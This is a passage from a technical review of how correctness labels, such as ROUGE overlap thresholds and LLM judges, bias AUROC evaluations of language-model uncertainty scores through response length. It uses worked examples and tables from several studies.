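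Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, express the shrinkage in terms of the number of wrong labels. If *e* of *N* labels are wrong at random in balanced data, a true AUROC of *A* is expected to shift by about (*e*/*N*)|2*A* − 1|. The best scores therefore lose the most. With 10 percent errors, the measured AUROC of a perfect score falls to about 0.90, while that of a score at chance level stays at 0.5. They also show that errors placed as harmfully as possible shift the AUROC by at most 2*e*/*N*, whatever its true value. With 10 percent errors, that limit is 0.20, compared with about 0.10 for random errors.

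### Label errors related to the score

Overlap labels based on ROUGE-L F1 are biased toward short responses, so their errors depend on length. Among correct responses, those labeled correct are shorter on average than those labeled incorrect. If the uncertainty score rises with length, those labeled correct also have lower uncertainty on average. When two correct responses get different labels, the score is then more likely than not to agree with the labels, and the value in the table's second row rises above 0.5. The same bias raises the chance of agreement in the other rows.

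Let *D* be the sum of these changes, each weighted by its share of pairs. Then

$$\hat{A} - 0.5 = (p_1 + p_0 - 1)(A - 0.5) + D.$$

Unlike the shrinkage factor, *D* is different for each score. Its sign depends on which way the label errs and which way the score moves with length:

| Label error | Score rises with length | Score falls with length |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects long right responses or accepts short wrong ones, as ROUGE-L F1 tends to | *D* positive: inflation | *D* negative: deflation |
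| Accepts long wrong responses, as ROUGE-L recall can | *D* negative: deflation | *D* positive: inflation |

Santilli and colleagues state that label errors inflate a score's AUROC when they are negatively correlated with the score and deflate it when they are positively correlated. They are describing wrong responses that the label marks as right. When the label marks right responses as wrong, the signs are reversed. The errors that inflate AUROC then fall on the responses with the highest uncertainty, so they are positively correlated with the score. Overlap labels on short-answer questions often reject correct answers, so anyone who correlates label errors with scores without separating the two kinds of error could get the direction backwards.

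An uncertainty score is normally computed without access to the label, and the label without access to the score. Santilli and colleagues conclude that any relation between them must come from something in the question or the response that affects both. Length is their main example, but unusual words might also raise the model's uncertainty and lower the overlap with the reference. Judge labels can have this problem too. If the same model judges the answers and supplies the uncertainty score, its mistakes could affect both.

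Medical researchers have this problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test against another imperfect test. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* reports that independent errors usually make the new test look worse than it is. Correlated errors can shift the result either way, but strongly correlated errors tend to make the test look better, according to the same paper. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which a new test detects 80 percent of sick patients and the reference test detects half of them. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96 percent.

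### From 0.5 to 0.83 without any information

Suppose a model gives 50 short responses and 50 long ones, and half of each group are right. The uncertainty score is simply the response's length. The overlap label grades the short responses correctly but marks every long one as wrong, which is quite possible under the ROUGE-L thresholds when references are one or two words long.

| Responses | Number | True label | Overlap label |
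|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 25 | right | right |
| Short and wrong | 25 | wrong | wrong |
| Long and right | 25 | right | wrong |
| Long and wrong | 25 | wrong | wrong |

With true labels, length has an AUROC of 0.5. In a quarter of the pairs, the right response is short and the wrong one is long, so length ranks them correctly. In another quarter the lengths are reversed, and it ranks them incorrectly. The remaining half are ties, and each counts as half a correct ranking.

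With overlap labels, only the 25 short right responses count as right, and the other 75 count as wrong. That makes 1,875 pairs. In 1,250 of them the response labeled wrong is long, and length ranks the pair as the labels do. The other 625 are ties. The measured AUROC is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1250 + 0.5 \times 625}{1875} \approx 0.83.$$

Here *p*₁ is 1 and *p*₀ is 2/3, so the same number of unrelated errors would have left the AUROC at 0.5. All of the apparent performance comes from *D*, which is 1/3.

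Some scores fall as responses get longer, as perplexity often does. If such a score is simply length with the sign reversed, its true AUROC is again 0.5, but every ranking flips and the measured AUROC is 0.17, which looks worse than guessing. A researcher might conclude that the score works well once reversed, when it contains no information in either direction.

The bias can also reverse a comparison between scores. Suppose a score has a true AUROC of 0.80 and is unrelated to length among right responses and among wrong ones. The overlap label's errors are then unrelated to this score, so they only lower its measured AUROC, to 0.70. Length has a measured AUROC of 0.83 on the same labels and appears to be the better detector. Whether label errors count as random therefore depends on the score as well as the label.

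A label that rejects only a share *q* of the long right responses distorts AUROC less. The length-only baseline then has an AUROC of 0.5 + *q*/(4 − *q*²), and the informative score has an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.6/(2 + *q*).

| Share of long right responses rejected | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-only baseline, true AUROC 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Informative score, true AUROC 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

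In real data, the bias can show up as a change in length's rank when the labeling method changes. Label errors unrelated to all the scores would, on average, leave the scores in the same order. In tests by Santilli and colleagues, length was competitive with other scores under overlap labels but ranked last under judge labels.

### How far the argument reaches

The proof for unrelated errors assumes that no two responses have the same score. But ties are common in token counts and in scores with only a few possible values, such as confidence stated in round numbers. The formula still holds if ties count as half, which is how Menon and colleagues define AUROC. If ties count as zero, the formula fails and 0.5 no longer means chance. In the example above, length would then have a true AUROC of 0.25 and a measured AUROC of 0.67.

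The argument for related errors has a larger gap. Santilli and colleagues show that errors in a score's favor raise the chance of agreement for each kind of pair. This means that the measured AUROC exceeds the shrunken value, but they conclude that it exceeds the true one. That conclusion holds only if *D* is larger than (2 − *p*₁ − *p*₀)(*A* − 0.5), which is the amount needed to make up for the shrinkage.

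A perfect score shows the difference clearly, because its AUROC of 1 cannot rise. Suppose half of all responses are right, and the label wrongly rejects 40 percent of the right responses in the half that the score ranks as more certain and 60 percent of those in the other half. These errors favor the score, so its measured AUROC is 0.87, above the 0.83 that unrelated errors would give but well below 1. The AUROC of a score near chance level shrinks very little, so even a small *D* inflates it. A shared length bias therefore most easily inflates the AUROC of weak scores, which often include the length-only baseline.

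A shared bias can change an AUROC ranking but does not always do so. The appendix of the same paper supports only a "potential reordering", which is correct, and the abstract's claim that "any mutual bias" skews AUROC rankings is too strong. In the table above, the bias is present as soon as the label rejects some long correct responses, but the order changes only when the label rejects more than three quarters of them. The AUROCs of two scores that depend on length in the same way may also rise together without changing order. Sometimes the AUROC does not change at all. If a score is at chance level and the label wrongly rejects equal numbers of its most certain and least certain correct responses, the errors depend on the score, but their effects cancel and the AUROC stays at 0.5. How much a shared bias should reduce trust in a ranking depends on the size of the bias and the gap between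 the scores.

Ielanskyi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different formula, which splits the responses into those with correct labels and those with flipped ones. For a pair with one response from each set, they assume a 0.5 chance that the score agrees with the labels, "by symmetry". This works when labels flip at random within each group, but not when flips follow length. In the worked example, every such pair has a long right response labeled wrong and a short right response labeled right, so length always agrees with the labels. Their formula gives 0.67 there instead of 0.83, which captures only half the inflation. They found no practical bias when they checked it on synthetic random data with 10 to 30 percent of labels flipped, but flips in random data need not track the score.

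For label errors that vary from case to case, *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) bounds how far a score's AUROC can fall short of the best possible one, under several assumptions. One is that, for every case, the probability of flipping a positive label and the probability of flipping a negative label add up to less than 1. An overlap label that rejects all long responses violates this assumption, because it rejects a right answer with probability 1 when the response is long. Long responses then get the same label whether they are right or wrong, and no method can recover the difference from the labels alone.

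### What correct labels leave open

If every label is correct, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are both 1. Only the pairs in the table's top row remain, *D* is zero, and the measured AUROC equals the true AUROC. This holds however strongly the score depends on length, because a shared bias requires label errors as well as a score that depends on length.

Even when all labels are correct, a score's AUROC may come entirely from length. If we change the example so that 40 of the 50 short responses are right but only 10 of the 50 long ones are, length has a true AUROC of 0.80. An elaborate score that is always higher for long responses and otherwise random also has an AUROC of 0.80. A third score might reach 0.80 by detecting errors equally well at every length. All three would look equal in a results table, but only the third would help someone who already knows how long each response is.

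Length often remains informative even with better labels. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the responses a judge marked wrong were still longer than the right ones, and their lengths varied more. In *U-Space*, length alone had an average AUROC of 0.686 across four question sets. Feature-Gaps, a score that needs supervised training, reached 0.688, and TokUR, which needs five passes through the model, was one point above length. Even if the labels were perfect, these figures would not show whether either score detects anything that length misses.

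## Studies that keep the answers and scores but change the correctness labels

Replacing the correctness labels while keeping the answers and scores is the most direct test of false measurement, because any change in AUROC must come from the labels. Santilli and colleagues and *The Illusion of Progress* both did this in 2025 and found that the AUROCs and the ranking of scores depend heavily on the labels, but it is less clear how much of this is due to length.

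### Eight scores under seven kinds of label

Santilli and colleagues tested four models of about 7 billion parameters: Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral. The questions came from NQ-Open (questions typed into Google), TriviaQA, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and SQuAD. The models answered from memory except on SQuAD, where the prompt included the relevant passage.

The eight uncertainty scores included sequence probability, perplexity, mean token entropy, semantic entropy and trained probes. The seven labeling methods were three overlap measures (ROUGE-L, ROUGE-1 and the SQuAD measure), two embedding measures (BERTScore and SentenceBERT) and two judges (AlignScore and Qwen2.5-72B with a grading prompt). For each labeling method, the researchers averaged each score's AUROC over the models and datasets.

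The ranking of the uncertainty scores changed with the correctness label. Sequence probability, perplexity and the probes moved the most. Two length-only baselines, one counting tokens and the other characters, were competitive with the real scores under overlap and embedding labels but came last under judge labels. Label errors unrelated to the scores would not cause such a reordering, so at least some of the errors must be related to them. Santilli and colleagues suggest that the same bias explains why sequence probability ranked so high in LM-Polygraph, a 2023 benchmark that used overlap labels.

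The probes' ranks could have changed for a reason other than length. The researchers trained one probe on judge labels and another on ROUGE-L recall labels, so a probe's rank may depend on whether the test labels contain the same errors as its training labels. The change in sequence probability's rank is better evidence about length, because that score isn't fitted to labels.

The results for ROUGE-L recall help separate the effect of length from other faults of word counting, because recall does not penalize extra words but still rejects synonyms. The ranking was fairly stable across recall with a threshold of 1 and the two judges. If synonyms were the main cause of the reordering, recall should have disagreed with the judges about as much as the other overlap labels did. The stability therefore suggests that the length penalty caused most of the reordering, although recall also had a different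 threshold from the other overlap labels.

The researchers had people mark 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to decide which labels to trust. The answers comprised 150 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, and each received four annotations. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The two judges' labels agreed best with the human marks, followed by those based on recall.

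This check has two limits. The prompted judge and the model that wrote the answers are both from the Qwen2.5 family, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges favor answers from related models. The instructions also told annotators to ignore their own knowledge and to accept extra detail unless it contradicted the reference. An answer that contains the reference and adds an unrelated falsehood would pass. Long answers have more room for such additions, so the human marks may also be biased toward length. This effect was probably small, because the models had to answer in one brief sentence.

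### Six scores under overlap and judge labels

*The Illusion of Progress* compared fewer labels but published every AUROC. For overlap labels, it used ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.3. For judge labels, it used GPT-4o-mini to mark each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and counted refusals as incorrect. The table shows the results for prompts without example answers. In each cell, the first AUROC uses overlap labels and the second uses judge labels.

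| Model and score | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: perplexity | 0.709 → 0.700 | 0.703 → 0.687 | 0.733 → 0.789 |
| Llama: length-normalized entropy | 0.521 → 0.605 | 0.558 → 0.611 | 0.563 → 0.636 |
| Llama: semantic entropy | 0.778 → 0.742 | 0.707 → 0.705 | 0.769 → 0.832 |
| Llama: Eigenscore | 0.816 → 0.686 | 0.720 → 0.638 | 0.752 → 0.734 |
| Llama: eRank | 0.825 → 0.632 | 0.754 → 0.621 | 0.717 → 0.660 |
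| Llama: LogDet | 0.511 → 0.515 | 0.521 → 0.536 | 0.604 → 0.509 |
| Mistral: perplexity | 0.852 → 0.584 | 0.516 → 0.500 | 0.843 → 0.627 |
| Mistral: length-normalized entropy | 0.718 → 0.645 | 0.734 → 0.657 | 0.586 → 0.596 |
| Mistral: semantic entropy | 0.836 → 0.729 | 0.784 → 0.701 | 0.726 → 0.707 |
| Mistral: Eigenscore | 0.873 → 0.669 | 0.803 → 0.648 | 0.775 → 0.652 |
| Mistral: eRank | 0.925 → 0.678 | 0.518 → 0.511 | 0.851 → 0.645 |
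| Mistral: LogDet | 0.628 → 0.508 | 0.562 → 0.518 | 0.843 → 0.606 |

AUROC fell in 28 of the 36 comparisons and rose in eight. Seven of the eight rises were for Llama, where the AUROC of length-normalized entropy rose by 0.05 to 0.08 on every dataset. Better labels should raise AUROC if the errors in the old labels were mostly unrelated to the score.

The study's abstract reports drops of up to 45.9 percent, the largest being for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The study calculated this percentage by dividing the difference by the lower AUROC. Dividing by the original AUROC, as is usual for a drop, gives 31 percent. The study uses the usual method in its comparison of prompts, so eRank's average drop for Llama appears as 20.2 percent in one table and 16.7 percent in another.

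Neither percentage is easy to interpret, because a useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. Perplexity's AUROC was 0.352 above chance under overlap labels and 0.084 above chance under judge labels, so it lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage.

The ranking of the scores also changed. Averaged over the three datasets, eRank had the highest AUROC of the six scores for Llama under overlap labels (0.765) but fell to fourth under judge labels (0.638). Semantic entropy rose from third to first, though its AUROC barely changed (0.751 to 0.760). For Mistral, semantic entropy overtook Eigenscore despite falling from 0.782 to 0.712, and the correlation between AUROCs under the two kinds of labels, across scores and datasets, was only 0.55.

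eRank shows how this can affect research. It looked promising under overlap labels, but under judge labels it no longer worked consistently, and the researchers reported it as a negative result. With overlap labels alone, they could have published it as an improvement on semantic entropy for Llama.

Adding five example answers to the prompt reduced most of the gaps. The next table gives the average change in AUROC across the three datasets when judge labels replace overlap labels.

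| Score | Llama, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| Length-normalized entropy | +0.07 | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Semantic entropy | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Eigenscore | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| eRank | −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| LogDet | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.13 | −0.04 |

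A short prompt with examples only partly fixes the length problem. The examples show the model that a one- or two-word answer is enough, so fewer correct answers are marked wrong by the overlap label for being too long. For Llama on NQ-Open, the share of answers marked correct was then almost the same under the two labels, at 28.1 and 29.2 percent. But the labels still differed on some answers, since eRank still lost 0.08 on that dataset. For Mistral, the examples hardly helped eRank, and the gap for length-normalized entropy grew.

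### A sign problem in perplexity's drop

When judge labels replace overlap labels for Mistral on NQ-Open, perplexity's AUROC drops sharply, more than that of the other five scores. This seems to contradict the theory. Perplexity tended to fall with length for this model (correlation −0.42), so overlap labels should have made it look worse than it is. The prompt setting used for the correlation is unknown, but a mismatch with the setting used for the AUROC results would not explain the contradiction, because perplexity's AUROC dropped both with and without examples in the prompt.

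The direction of the score may explain it. The study's appendix lists 216 AUROCs, including those for the length baselines, and none is below 0.5. Twelve are between 0.500 and 0.520. If the researchers had fixed the direction of every score in advance, some of these near-chance results would probably have fallen just below 0.5. They may therefore have reversed any score whose AUROC was below 0.5, although the paper does not mention this.

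If the AUROCs for perplexity were reversed, their original values were 0.148 under overlap labels and 0.416 under judge labels. The overlap labels would then have lowered the AUROC by 0.268, as the theory predicts, and the reversal would have made this look like an increase of the same size.

A second measure in the appendix, the area under the precision-recall curve, supports this explanation. The overlap label marked 92 percent of these answers as wrong, so a random score should have an area of about 0.92 for detecting wrong answers. Semantic entropy had 0.956 and perplexity only 0.664, even though their AUROCs were almost equal (0.836 and 0.852). This gap is hard to explain unless the two scores ranked the answers in opposite directions. The evidence is not conclusive, because perplexity's area is below 0.78, roughly the lowest value any ranking could have under the usual definition, so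 the appendix's figures must come from some other calculation.

If this explanation is right, perplexity was a poor uncertainty score for these answers under both types of label. With high perplexity read as uncertainty, as is normal, it would have flagged right answers more often than wrong ones. The drops for Eigenscore and eRank are better evidence of shared length bias, because both scores rise strongly with length and the theory predicts that overlap labels will inflate their measured performance.

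### What else changes with the labels

Even for those two scores, length may not explain the whole drop, because a judge differs from an overlap label in several ways. One question in the study asks for something that a topographic map shows. The model answered "Elevation" and the reference was "Relief", so the overlap label rejected a one-word answer that was essentially right. A judge can also correct errors like this, which are unrelated to length.

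Overlap labels can also be too lenient. For Llama on SQuAD with five examples, the overlap label accepted 22.0 percent of the answers and the judge accepted 18.3 percent, so at least 3.7 percent of the answers were accepted by the overlap label but rejected by the judge. Some of these may be short wrong answers that share a word with the reference, an error that depends on length, but the study does not sort them by cause.

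ROUGE separated the answers that the judge accepted from those it rejected fairly well when used as a continuous measure, with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral without examples. It did better than BERTScore, BLEU (another overlap measure) and two other automatic measures. Part of the problem therefore comes from using a single threshold of 0.3 for every question and model, which discards much of the information in the ROUGE score.

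With five examples, Llama refused to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions and 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions, about a fifth of each. Responses that the judge labels as refusals count as wrong, and most refusals would also fail the overlap test because they contain no answer. Refusals probably explain little of the gap between labels, but under either label, a score can have a higher AUROC because it separates refusals, rather than false answers, from correct answers.

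Length could also have inflated Eigenscore's AUROC by more than the drop in the table. Replacing the labels removes errors that inflated a score's AUROC, but it also removes unrelated errors that had pulled it toward 0.5. If the score rises with length and is better than chance, the first change lowers its AUROC and the second raises it. A cleaner test would correct only the label errors that length caused, but neither study did this.

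### How reliable the judges are

*The Illusion of Progress* justified its choice of judge by comparing it with human marks on 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. Three annotators marked each answer, and the sample was chosen to include many answers on which the judge and the overlap label disagreed. Agreement with the human marks was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for the overlap label.

The published rates match a sample in which people marked 70 answers as wrong and 130 as right. The overlap label and the judge each marked 67 of the 70 wrong answers as wrong. The overlap label also marked 100 of the 130 right answers as wrong, compared with 24 for the judge. The appendix describes the sample as disagreements between the two labels, but these counts imply that they agreed on at least 64 of the wrong answers. Because of how the sample was selected, the check is good evidence about which label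 to trust when they conflict, but it does not give either label's error rate on the whole dataset.

In this sample, the judge wrongly rejected 24 answers and wrongly accepted three. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found a similar imbalance among 624 answers. A judge that compared each answer with the reference wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted five, mostly because the references were incomplete. If a question has several correct answers and the reference lists only one, a judge that follows the reference will reject the others.

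If strict errors fall mainly on long answers, as the errors of overlap labels do, they inflate the measured AUROC of scores that rise with length. Neither study reports whether its strict errors fall mainly on long answers, but the invented example with 50 short and 50 long answers gives a rough worst case. If a judge rejected 24 of every 130 right answers, all of them long, it would reject 37 percent of the long right answers. Length alone would then have a measured AUROC of 0.60 instead of 0.50, compared with 0.83 under an overlap label that rejects every long right answer. A strict judge could therefore leave a noticeable bias, though a much smaller one than the overlap label does.

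### Do judges have a length bias of their own?

Relabeling may replace one length bias with another, because judges are known to favor long answers when they choose between two responses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this with 50 pairs in which the longer response elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts. On a scale where zero means no preference, three models favored the longer version by 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude slightly favored the shorter one, at −0.12. The same study cut 25 thorough answers to about 40 percent of their length, so that the longer version was more complete. All four models then preferred the longer version in 88 to 100 percent of cases, so they were responding to content as well as length.

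A judge that prefers the more elaborate of two responses may still mark an answer incorrect for giving the wrong year, especially if the prompt includes the right one. If the preference does carry over to correctness labels, the judge will accept too many long wrong answers. That would lower the AUROCs of uncertainty scores that rise with length, whereas overlap labels inflate them. The judge-label AUROCs for Eigenscore and eRank would then be too low, and part of their apparent drop would come from errors in the new labels.

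Direct measurements of how judge errors vary with length give mixed results. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) divided the outputs in six datasets into four groups by length and measured the accuracy of four strong judges in each group. Accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets, including one where the judges assess whether a single output is correct. On a writing dataset, some judges did better on longer outputs. The researchers concluded that the relationship depends on the dataset.

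A judge that is less accurate on long answers does not necessarily bias AUROC in one direction. If both strict and lenient errors become more common as answers get longer, their effects on the AUROC of a score that rises with length partly cancel. Researchers need both error rates at each length to predict the bias, so overall accuracy is not enough.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) checked its judge on 500 facts in total and found no decline in accuracy with length. The judge was right on 92 percent of the facts from short answers and 94 percent of those from long ones, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample this small. The judge also marked individual facts instead of whole responses, which probably makes length matter less.

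Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to inspect the commands that an AI agent sends to software tools and flag details that the user never supplied. When checked against labels that a person had verified, the model's errors had a correlation of 0.173 with the length of the command's arguments. Length therefore accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in errors.

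Their results show no steady trend with length. The judge's AUROC was 0.894 in the shortest quarter of the commands, 0.926 and 0.968 in the middle quarters, and 0.903 in the longest. It was 0.803 in the longest tenth, but that group had only 31 cases, so the estimate is very uncertain. A small model that checks commands without a reference answer is also quite different from a large one that grades answers against a reference.

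Long answers can cause another problem if the judge has criteria for only part of the text. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted single errors into medical answers and had models grade both versions against a rubric, a list of criteria. The two versions often got the same score, especially when the criteria did not cover the error. In a related test with 490 pairs of correct and false answers, removing the criteria that check specific facts raised the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs from 3.6 to 39 percent. A short reference answer may work like a narrow rubric, since it gives the judge one fact to check and no information about the rest of a long response. Padding seems to matter less, as Farrow and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which irrelevant additions changed rubric scores far less than negated sentences did.

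The study most relevant to uncertainty scores is *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, which tested whether judge errors lead researchers to choose the wrong confidence rule. On the pooled pilot answers, all of its judges led to the same choice as human graders, but within a single dataset and model the choices sometimes differed. The study made 48 comparisons, testing six pairs of rules on eight groups of answers. When the judge graded on a five-point scale, its systematic errors favored the wrong rule in 29 comparisons with one judging model and 21 with another. When the judge only chose an error category, which a fixed table converted to a grade, this happened in four comparisons with each model.

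The same researchers also tested whether the number of label errors or their placement caused wrong choices. In one case, labels from the five-point judge had led to the wrong choice of confidence rule for a model's TriviaQA answers. The researchers shuffled the judge's errors among answers with the same label, which kept the number of errors the same but broke their link to particular answers. The wrong choice recurred in only 8.2 percent of the shuffles. This shows in practice how related and unrelated label errors differ, although the study does not show that length linked the errors to the confidence rules.

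On balance, the evidence supports judge labels over overlap labels for short factual answers. An overlap label with a fixed threshold rejects every answer above a certain length, while length has smaller measured effects on judges, and these vary in direction. The case is weaker for long responses, where judges have more to check and fewer studies have compared them with people. Santilli and colleagues recommend testing a judge against human labels before using it on a new task. Such a test should report, for each range of response lengths, how often the judge rejects correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, because a judge can have high overall agreement with people and still be biased.

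### Reducing the dependence on one label

Ielanskyi and colleagues asked how much a researcher could improve an uncertainty score's apparent performance by choosing the correctness labels that favor it most. They counted how often each score ranked among the top three on question-answering datasets, once with labels from several judges and once with the labeling method and settings most favorable to that score.

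| Score | In the top three with several judges | In the top three with the most favorable label |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Sequence probability of the most likely answer | 38% | 69% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Length-normalized semantic entropy | 56% | 67% |

The choice of correctness labels could make almost every score look better, including plain length. The lowest token probability gained the most, quadrupling its share of top-three places. A researcher who tries several correctness thresholds and keeps the one that seems to work best could unintentionally produce the same effect.

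Their main remedy for question answering is to average the AUROCs from several judges, which should differ in model and prompt. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, or roughly ±0.08 at 95 percent confidence, which is as large as many of the differences between published scores. Using four judges cut the standard deviation by about half, and using more than about ten added little benefit. Averaging removes much of the arbitrariness of a single judge, but not a bias that all the judges share, such as leniency toward long answers.

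Ielanskyi and colleagues graded answers exactly on BigCodeBench, where unit tests check whether a program works, and on COLLIE, where a program checks whether a text meets given constraints. Many different texts can satisfy the same COLLIE constraints, so comparing an answer with one reference makes little sense. On COLLIE, approximate labels produced a ranking of the uncertainty scores that correlated with the ranking from exact grading only when the labels came from the largest judge models, with a prompt adapted to the task. Success on short factual questions is therefore weak evidence that a judge will work on other tasks.

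They also proposed tests that need no correctness label. One checks whether uncertainty is higher for questions that have no known answer or whose answer isn't in the supplied text. Another checks whether uncertainty rises as more words in a passage are shuffled. These tests avoid grading errors, but they don't measure how well a score identifies wrong answers. Length can also still confound them, since the length of the model's answer was a very strong signal of shuffling.

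Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, summarize the results across these many tests. Each combination of model and dataset counts as a game between two uncertainty scores, and the score with the higher AUROC wins. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one that the higher-rated score wins. Combining the results this way makes it harder to pick out a few favorable ones from a large table. However, biased correctness labels still push every game in the same direction, so the ratings are biased too.

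### Labels in current work

Overlap labels are still in use in 2026. Qiao and colleagues used ROUGE-L F1 and an embedding label with a threshold of 0.9 on their four main datasets, and only a word-overlap label on a fifth. None of the five datasets had judge labels.

The perplexity results suggest that this choice matters. On SQuAD and CoQA, perplexity scored below 0.5 for both Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 under both labels, and the embedding label gave the lower figure each time. For Qwen2.5 on CoQA, for example, perplexity scored 0.412 under the overlap label and 0.304 under the embedding label. For Gemma-2 and Mistral, it scored above 0.5 on both datasets. Judge labels for the same answers would help show whether perplexity really fails on some models or whether the existing labels mark as wrong long, correct answers to which the model gave low perplexity.

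Qiao and colleagues' score beat perplexity by an average of 0.15 under overlap labels and 0.18 under embedding labels. They also tested it on RAGTruth responses labeled by people, where the margin was 0.11. The advantage over perplexity therefore doesn't depend entirely on automatic labels. But the RAGTruth responses were different from the others, so the change in margin doesn't measure the effect of the labels.

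*OpenHalDet* uses a judge for all 17 of its datasets, including mathematics and code, where a program could check many of the answers. It excludes refusals, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as wrong, so AUROCs from the two studies are not directly comparable. Both use GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, so any length bias in that model would affect both sets of results.

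## Studies of whether longer responses are wrong more often

If longer responses are wrong more often, a score that reflects length gives real information about errors. Checking whether they are wrong more often requires labels that do not penalize length, such as judge labels or exact grading. With such labels, the AUROC of length alone has ranged from about 0.42 to 0.97. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions and in how researchers collected the responses.

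### Short factual answers

*The Illusion of Progress* tested three baselines that use only response length: the length of the single low-temperature response, the mean length of the ten sampled responses, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. The table gives AUROCs under judge labels, averaged over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The study does not state the prompt setting for its main comparison, but the numbers match its appendix results for prompts with five examples.

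| Score | Llama, five examples | Mistral, five examples | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one response | 0.671 | 0.693 | 0.643 | 0.644 |
| Mean length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.680 | 0.645 |
| Spread of the ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.530 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.760 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 | 0.725 | 0.570 |
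| Length-normalized entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 | 0.617 | 0.633 |
| Eigenscore | 0.746 | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.678 | 0.697 | 0.638 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.648 | 0.641 | 0.520 | 0.544 |

The study concludes that simple length measures often match or exceed more complex methods. For Mistral, the length of one response beat perplexity and length-normalized entropy in both prompt settings. For Llama with examples in the prompt, it beat only LogDet. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the length of one response in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and prompt setting, but mean length came closer. With examples in the prompt, mean length tied with semantic entropy for Llama on NQ-Open and slightly exceeded it for Mistral on SQuAD (0.705 against 0.698).

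Mean length and spread need the same ten samples as semantic entropy, so they save only the step of grouping answers by meaning. The spread may also be a crude measure of disagreement between samples, since it is zero when a model gives the same answer ten times, while ten different answers usually differ in length. That would explain why the spread reached 0.806 for Llama on TriviaQA with examples, when the length of one response reached only 0.640. For Mistral without examples, however, the spread was barely better than chance.

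These results seem to conflict with those of Santilli and colleagues, whose length baselines ranked last under judge labels, but part of the conflict is only apparent. A score can rank last with an AUROC of 0.65 if all the others do better. Santilli and colleagues also measured the length of a single response, so the stronger results for mean length don't contradict theirs. *The Illusion of Progress* compared length with some weak scores, such as LogDet, but that doesn't fully explain the conflict. Compared only with perplexity, length-normalized entropy and semantic entropy, length comes second for Mistral in both settings, though it comes last for Llama with examples.

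The prompts may explain more. Santilli and colleagues prompted models to answer in a complete sentence, while *The Illusion of Progress* prompted them to answer "as briefly as possible". Much of a complete sentence restates the question, so its length depends on the question's wording, which may be unrelated to whether the answer is right. Bare answers don't vary in length for this reason. Consistent with this, adding five short examples to Mistral's prompt raised the AUROC of length by 0.03 to 0.06 on all three datasets. For Llama, the AUROC rose on two datasets but fell from 0.691 to 0.640 on TriviaQA.

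Refusals, which *The Illusion of Progress* counts as wrong, are another possible explanation. "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than a name or a date. When the model has to answer in a full sentence, the length of a refusal is not unusual.

The published counts are enough to bound this effect. The AUROC of length is a weighted average of two AUROCs, one comparing refusals with right answers and the other comparing all other wrong answers with right answers. The first is at most 1, which would mean that every refusal was longer than every right answer. Setting it to 1 gives the lowest value of the second that fits the data. The last column of the table gives this lower bound for prompts with five examples.

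| Model and dataset | Refusals as a share of wrong answers | AUROC of length | Lowest possible AUROC without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | 27% | 0.686 | 0.57 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 27% | 0.687 | 0.57 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 8% | 0.640 | 0.61 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 5% | 0.664 | 0.65 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 7% | 0.685 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 1% | 0.729 | 0.73 |

For Llama, refusals could account for more than half of length's advantage over chance on NQ-Open and SQuAD. They could also explain why the examples raised the AUROC on those two datasets, since Llama refused 139 NQ-Open questions without examples and 692 with them. Refusals cannot explain the results for Mistral, whose AUROC is highest on TriviaQA, where it refused only 11 of 3,842 questions.

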